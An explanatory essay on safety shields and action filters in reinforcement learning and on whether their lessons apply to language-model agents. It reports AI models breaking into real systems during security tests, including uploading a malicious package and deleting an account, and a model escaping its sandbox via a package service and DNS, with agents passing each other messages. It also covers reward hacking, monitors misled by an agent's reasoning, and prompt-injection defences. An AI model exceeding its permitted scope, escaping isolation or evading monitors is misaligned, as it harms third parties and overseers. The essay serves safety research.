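*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) found that, when run without a shield, agents trained without one were safer than agents trained with one. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or to make its opponent crash by cutting it off.

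At each crossing, the snake chooses a corridor, and a probabilistic shield blocks choices with too high a risk of collision over the next several steps. A strict version uses a threshold of 1% and a permissive one uses 50%.

The team also tested "informed" shields, which deducted 100 points for every blocked action, the same penalty as for losing a game. The agent received this penalty without carrying out the action.

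All the agents used deep Q-learning and trained for 270,000 steps. One group's reward encouraged them to cut off the opponent, which meant getting dangerously close to it. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each policy won after training.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a strict shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
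| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 | 184 |

A snake can also lose because its opponent eats its own apples faster, so wins do not measure safety directly. But no snake lost through a collision with the strict shield on, so the last column roughly estimates how many of each policy's wins depended on the shield. That number is three to five times as large for the agents that trained with a shield. The researchers also counted collisions separately and found the same pattern.

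The gaps are too large to be chance variation over 1,000 games. But the table seems to cover only one trained policy per row, so some of the difference could come from lucky or unlucky training runs.

A second group of agents had a reward that encouraged more caution and favoured eating apples. Agents trained without a shield again had fewer collisions than those trained with one. Among the shielded agents, those trained with a strict shield and penalties had clearly fewer collisions than the others.

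A penalty of 100 points did not teach the agents to avoid collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield often blocks an action several moves before the collision it might cause, which makes the danger harder to recognise. The network has to learn which corridors could lead to a collision later, given the positions of both snakes, whereas an agent that crashes gets a much clearer signal.

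The penalty is also the same whatever the degree of risk. Under the strict shield, an agent loses 100 points for choosing a corridor with a 2% risk of collision, just as it does for choosing one where a collision is certain. An unshielded agent would lose only about 2 points on average from crashes in the first corridor, so its experience reflects how dangerous each choice is.

### Why the two experiments disagree

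The main difference is that the Snake policies had to play without further learning as soon as the researchers removed the shield, while Carr's agents could continue training for thousands of episodes. Carr's agents committed many violations during that time if the shield had been removed suddenly. Carr's results show that training with a shield and then without one can be better than never having a shield, but not that shielded training alone produces a safe policy.

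The unshielded agents also differed in skill. In Snake, the unshielded agent learned to win 87% of the time, so a shield could help it only a little. Carr's unshielded agents had incomplete information and rarely found the goal by chance, and some never learned their task. A shield that led them to their first rewards helped them considerably.

The size of the crash penalty is a less likely explanation. In Avoid and Obstacle, Carr and colleagues set the penalty for a violation equal to the reward for success, and the Snake agents in the table likewise lost 100 points for a defeat and gained 100 for a win. In Refuel and Evade, though, the agent could learn to avoid crashes only from the reward it missed by crashing.

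The learning algorithms and the shields also differed, and neither experiment isolates their effects. A more direct comparison would be to stop training Carr's agents when the shield is switched off, or to remove the shield gradually in Snake.

### Several unsafe actions with the same result

When actions are continuous, such as the acceleration of a car, a safety filter typically replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a side effect they call action aliasing. The filter turns several unsafe actions into the same safe one, so the agent cannot tell them apart by their results.

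Suppose a car can choose any acceleration between −1 and 1, but because of traffic ahead the filter allows at most 0.2. Gentle braking is best, and an executed acceleration of a leads to a return of

10 − 10(a + 0.3)²

| Proposed acceleration | Executed acceleration | Return |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.5 |

If the policy proposes 0.6, it should learn to propose −0.3. Many algorithms for continuous actions train a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and then shift the policy in the direction that raises that estimate. Here a perfect critic gives 0.59, 0.6 and 0.61 the same value, so the policy stays at 0.6. If someone then removes the filter, the car will accelerate at 0.6 towards the traffic.

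In this version, the designers treat the filter as part of the environment, and the critic evaluates the acceleration the policy proposed. They can instead treat the filter as part of the policy, so that the critic evaluates the acceleration the car carried out. At 0.2, the return then falls at a rate of 10 per unit of acceleration, which correctly indicates that the car should accelerate less.

To update the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the filter. By the chain rule, it multiplies the −10 by the rate at which the executed acceleration changes with the proposed one. Around 0.6 this rate is zero, because the car executes 0.2 whether the policy proposes slightly more or slightly less, so the policy again does not change. With several action dimensions, the filter removes only the part of the update perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

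Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy, but the two versions can learn differently. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic's errors may happen to push the policy out of the unsafe range, because a trained critic is never perfectly flat there. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient in that range is exactly zero, so the policy gets no such push. For some algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, both versions make identical updates.

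Aliasing can be harmless to safety while the filter stays on, since the car executes 0.2 whenever it proposes a higher value. Oh and colleagues guarantee the best safe performance with the filter still in use. The agents in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn task strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections, and they also keep the same filter after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the filter is necessary because the guarantee for the filtered actions does not extend to the policy without it.

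Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC to train simulated robots behind a safety filter, with a reward that penalised collisions. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to aliasing, which led SAC to overvalue unsafe actions, and to a lack of training data from near-collisions.

### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to reduce the reward whenever the filter intervenes, by

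w × (proposed action − executed action)²

In the car example, the penalty is 0.64w for proposing 1.0 and 0.16w for proposing 0.6, so the critic's estimates now rise as the proposal approaches 0.2. Once exploration takes the proposals below 0.2, the policy learns from the ordinary reward to propose −0.3.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering a small robot around obstacles, and controlling a building's heat pump and battery. The table shows results for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always proposes the same action in the same state, with the filter treated as part of the environment and w set to 0.5.

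| Task | Corrections without penalty | Corrections with penalty | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −29.3 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 64 | −49.4 | −43.8 |
| Robot among obstacles | 84 | 80 | −34.2 | −32.7 |
| Building energy | 17 | 0.4 | −16.1 | −20.0 |

The filter stayed on during these tests, so they measure how much each policy relied on it, not how often the policy would crash without it. The TD3 pendulum agent needed almost no corrections, even without a penalty. An agent trained on the same task with another algorithm, A2C, needed an average of 170 corrections without the penalty and 0.5 with it.

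The penalty worked well for the quadrotor, though the agent still proposed many unsafe actions, with 64 corrections. In the building task, the penalty nearly eliminated corrections but reduced the return. It hardly helped the robot among obstacles, where an obstacle always made the most direct route from start to goal unsafe. Raising w to 2 increased the corrections to 97 and lowered the return to −48.

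When the filter was treated as part of the policy and no remedy was applied, TD3 received much less reward on every task except the pendulum. Markgraf and colleagues tried two remedies for this version. One adds the size of the current correction directly to the policy's training objective, which can push a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but not further inside. The other trains a second critic to predict all future corrections. With the better remedy for each task, this version matched or outperformed the version in the table when that one used its penalty, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

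### Driving without the shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft, reports a more encouraging result than the Snake experiments. Zoon trained a car in the CARLA simulator to follow traffic in a single lane. The agent ranked its possible actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked one that it predicted to be safe.

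Zoon tried two ways of teaching the agent about overruled actions. The first adds a made-up experience to the replay buffer whenever the shield overrules the agent's preferred action, recording that action as if it had ended the episode with the collision penalty. The second changes the network's training objective so that overruled actions cannot keep a high estimated return relative to the others.

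Zoon trained five agents with each method and ran each for 100 episodes.

| Training | Shield during test | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Off | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Shield and made-up experiences | Off | 0 | 6.0 |
| Shield and changed objective | Off | 0 | 7.0 |
| Shield only | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Shield only | On | 0 | 6.5 |

Agents trained with only a shield learned little about avoiding collisions. At the end of training, the shield was still overriding about one in three of their actions. Agents trained with either teaching method proposed far fewer unsafe actions and had no collisions after the shield was removed, which makes them safer than the agents that had learned from real crashes.

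Zoon suggests that the shield also overrules actions that would not directly cause a collision, so the agent gets more warnings and may learn to drive a little more safely. The Snake agents also received many warnings, but their task was harder. Whether a car can stop in time depends mainly on its speed and the gap ahead, while the risk in Snake depends on the positions and future moves of two snakes.

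The zero in the table is also based on limited driving. At 6 metres per second and no more than 30 seconds per episode, the five agents covered at most about 90 kilometres in total. An average of one collision every 30 kilometres would still be consistent with that record. One training run with the changed objective also failed completely, and Zoon replaced it.

### Copying the filter's decisions

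Gadipudi and colleagues went further and trained the policy to imitate the filter. Their system creates artificial situations in which a robot is near an obstacle or another robot and moving toward it. It calculates what the filter would do in each one and trains the policy to do the same. No robot has to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

The rest of the training uses only actions that the robots carried out, so the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an unsafe action that the filter corrected. This avoids the aliasing problem.

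The resulting policies, using only local observations and no filter, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. There were 300 episodes in each of six settings, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate in any one setting is about 1%. An existing method that trains with a filter and adds safety terms to the reward had collisions in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded settings.

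The researchers also prove a limit on how far imitation errors can take a robot into its safety margin. The filter limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its remaining distance from the margin. If the policy never exceeds this speed limit by more than ν, the robot can enter the margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. With α at 2 per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, the robot could enter by at most 5 centimetres, so a 10-centimetre margin would prevent a collision. The proof covers robots that control their velocity directly, and the excess must stay within ν in every state they reach, including those the artificial examples did not cover.

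## Does the result carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can act: it writes a command, a program runs it, and the output comes back as text for the next decision. The experiments with small agents suggest an argument about these much larger ones:

1. Small agents trained by reward often keep entering unsafe states.
2. Developers train language-model agents partly by reward as well.
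3. Language-model agents will therefore probably keep some unsafe behaviour after training.
4. So something outside the model has to limit what they can do.

The conclusion looks right, but the small agents are only modest evidence for it. The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A grid-world agent starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about theft and hacking before it receives its first reward, and it can follow an instruction it has never seen before. The argument therefore needs the two kinds of agent to fail for similar reasons, as well as to share a training method. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to check whether they do.

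### Break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret, the "flag". The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

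Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its practice target without finding the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped after identifying them as real.

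In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times without success, and during the run it broke into a third party's machine.

The UK government's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), with effects on real people and organisations.

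All these agents had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The rates come from demanding tests, much as the gravity and crossroads results come from environments built to be difficult.

### Which of the four causes apply?

All four causes found in small agents have a counterpart in language models. Rare situations and missing information clearly contributed to the break-ins, but the evidence that the reward or forgetting contributed is much weaker.

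Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem. None of them had covered the rare combination of mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and a task with no permitted solution. When Anthropic later recreated those conditions in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to the real world, because the models correctly described their surroundings as simulated.

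Anthropic also searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident of similar severity. This offers limited reassurance, because only 9.2 million of the records, about 2%, showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and few of those runs would have had the same combination of conditions.

The newer models' behaviour also varied sharply between situations. Anthropic restarted the recorded incidents just before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action. Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's attack but almost never declined at the equivalent point in the research model's attack, so testing it only on the first incident would have missed the problem.

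The agents had received a false statement about their surroundings. Anthropic tested which information would have changed Opus 4.7's behavior by editing the record of the incident and rerunning the model. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real company.

| Added information | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
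| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator that prohibits access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made none. The lack of effect from the second kind of evidence fits the model's written reasoning, in which it had already described the website as real.

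Yet the model could have worked this out without help. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised access to a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. But ownership or permission came up in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Similarly, in the Obstacle maze, an agent with a list of safe actions failed to use it. A single clear instruction fixed the language model's behaviour, however, while the small agent would have needed more training.

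Giving Mythos 5 more information did not work as well. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and it kept attacking when Anthropic gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which is far too high a standard of proof. If breaking into a real system is 100 times as bad as capturing the flag is good, a chance of just over 1% that the system is real should be enough to stop.

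Language models can also learn shortcuts that earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a programming agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic says it is removing training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

It is less clear that the reward caused these break-ins. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and found no single root cause. The habit appeared in records from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which it should have done if the reward had directly favoured it.

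Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on harmless data can weaken a language model's refusal of harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). This is fairly similar to the agent that forgets and returns to the ledge. As with small agents, freezing the weights prevents this forgetting.

Anthropic's results don't suggest forgetting in these cases. Biased reasoning has generally declined from one released model to the next, and adding more alignment tasks to the reinforcement learning reduced it further. The extra tasks may work partly as a reminder, like old successes mixed back into training data, but the experiment did not test this.

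The comparison therefore supports step 3, although for somewhat different reasons than step 2 suggests. The language models could already state that hacking strangers is wrong, but they failed to apply this in a situation that nobody had tested.

### The case for a guarantee

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for step 4 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee that others can check. Their framework has three parts:

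- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

The drone's shield has the same structure on a tiny scale. The map and the wind are the world model, "never enter a building" is the specification, and the marking procedure serves as the verifier. A proof would also address the weakness that the break-ins exposed, because it would cover situations that never came up in a test.

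As with a shield, the guarantee depends on the model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the world model is wrong with probability δ. The total chance of harm is then at most

ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%. A stronger proof that lowered ε to one in a billion would hardly change the bound.

Critics focus on this point. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He also argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Proving what a new molecule does, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond anything biologists have.

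Writing the specification is just as difficult. It is easy to label a building on a grid, but nobody can list all the states that count as "harm." Making proofs easier to write does not solve this, because a proof starts from the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe options for each part of their framework, from weak to very strong, and do not assume that a complete world model is available now. A world model can include uncertainty about what it doesn't cover. This makes the framework more flexible, but a cautious model of a poorly understood world tends to rule out too much. Shields based on belief supports had the same problem when every observation could be a mistake.

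In the break-ins, the agents violated a rule that was roughly "do not enter a computer system without its owner's permission". To enforce it exactly, a verifier would need a record of who owns every machine on the internet and what each owner has agreed to. A much cruder rule, "send nothing outside this network", requires only a list of permitted addresses. Anthropic believes that this kind of isolation would have prevented all four incidents if it had worked as intended.

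Developers can therefore enforce some useful limits without solving the general problem. But the crude rule makes an agent less useful, because it also stops the agent from looking up documentation or installing software.

OpenAI has a related but looser goal, the safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. It need not contain a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

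### Checking actions against written rules

Developers can get partial protection by writing rules for particular actions and checking each action before it runs. This is the closest existing equivalent of a shield for language-model agents. The important difference is that it usually doesn't calculate where an action might lead several steps later.

Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (2025) built a language for such rules in *AgentSpec*. Each rule has a trigger event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, when an agent is about to delete a file, a rule might check whether the file is outside the project folder and, if it is, require the user to confirm. In their experiments, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by programming agents and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated household tasks.

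People wrote those rules with the dangers in mind. The researchers also asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rules for the household agents, and these caught about 71% of the risky actions. A newer model might do better, but the experiment shows that safety depends heavily on the rules, even when the software enforces them all correctly.

Two other experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Some of the emails and web pages in these tasks contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) restricted which tools an agent could use and what inputs it could give them. A banking agent, for example, might be allowed to pay only certain accounts. With these restrictions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2% to 2.2%.

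*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL refuses to run an action if its data comes from a source that the security policy does not allow for that purpose. It solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. The proof covers only the flow of data under the stated policy, so the agent could still take a harmful action that the policy allows.

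These results support step 4 more directly than any grid world result, because the agents are language models and the checks work without retraining the agents. But the results come from prepared tasks, and in AgentDojo the danger comes from an attacker. An agent that goes too far on its own, as Opus 4.7 did, may do so through an action that no rule covers.

Many safeguards in deployed products are classifiers, which learn to recognise dangerous actions from examples. Anthropic tested several on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filter from one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filter in its programming tool would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor relied on that description.

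In that last failure, the monitor was separate from the policy but relied on the agent for its information about the world, so it repeated the agent's error. A shield rule that checks the destination address of each message would not have this weakness.

### Enforced limits can fail too

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated environment during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model got out through an internal service for downloading software packages, which was accessible from the isolated environment and had access to the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave each other messages.

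The designers evidently treated the package service as part of the enclosure, but it was also a way out. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving a building off the drone's map, but a capable agent searches for such mistakes, whereas wind would expose one only by chance.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's response in November. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its own models keep trying to break out of the environment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company does not claim that escape is impossible.

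On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

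How much a second barrier helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If each fails in 1% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, both fail in only 0.01% of attempts, but the second adds no protection against a configuration error that opens both.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This limits damage but is not a shield in the strict sense, because a harmful action may already have taken effect.

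OpenAI holds that training a model to behave as intended cannot yet prevent harm by itself, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start to use a model for real work, the model needs access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour, supported by classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates misuse.

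Isolation is therefore strongest when the model does the least outside work. As the agent becomes more useful, safety depends more on its learned behavior, which OpenAI tests each time before allowing wider use.

The evidence for that learned safety is still thin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining catastrophic harm. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from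 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is one informed judgement rather than an investigation. If it is right, the main protection in the summer of 2026 was that the models could not yet do enough damage, rather than anything they had learned or any limit enforced on them. Anthropic says one limitation of its own argument is that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
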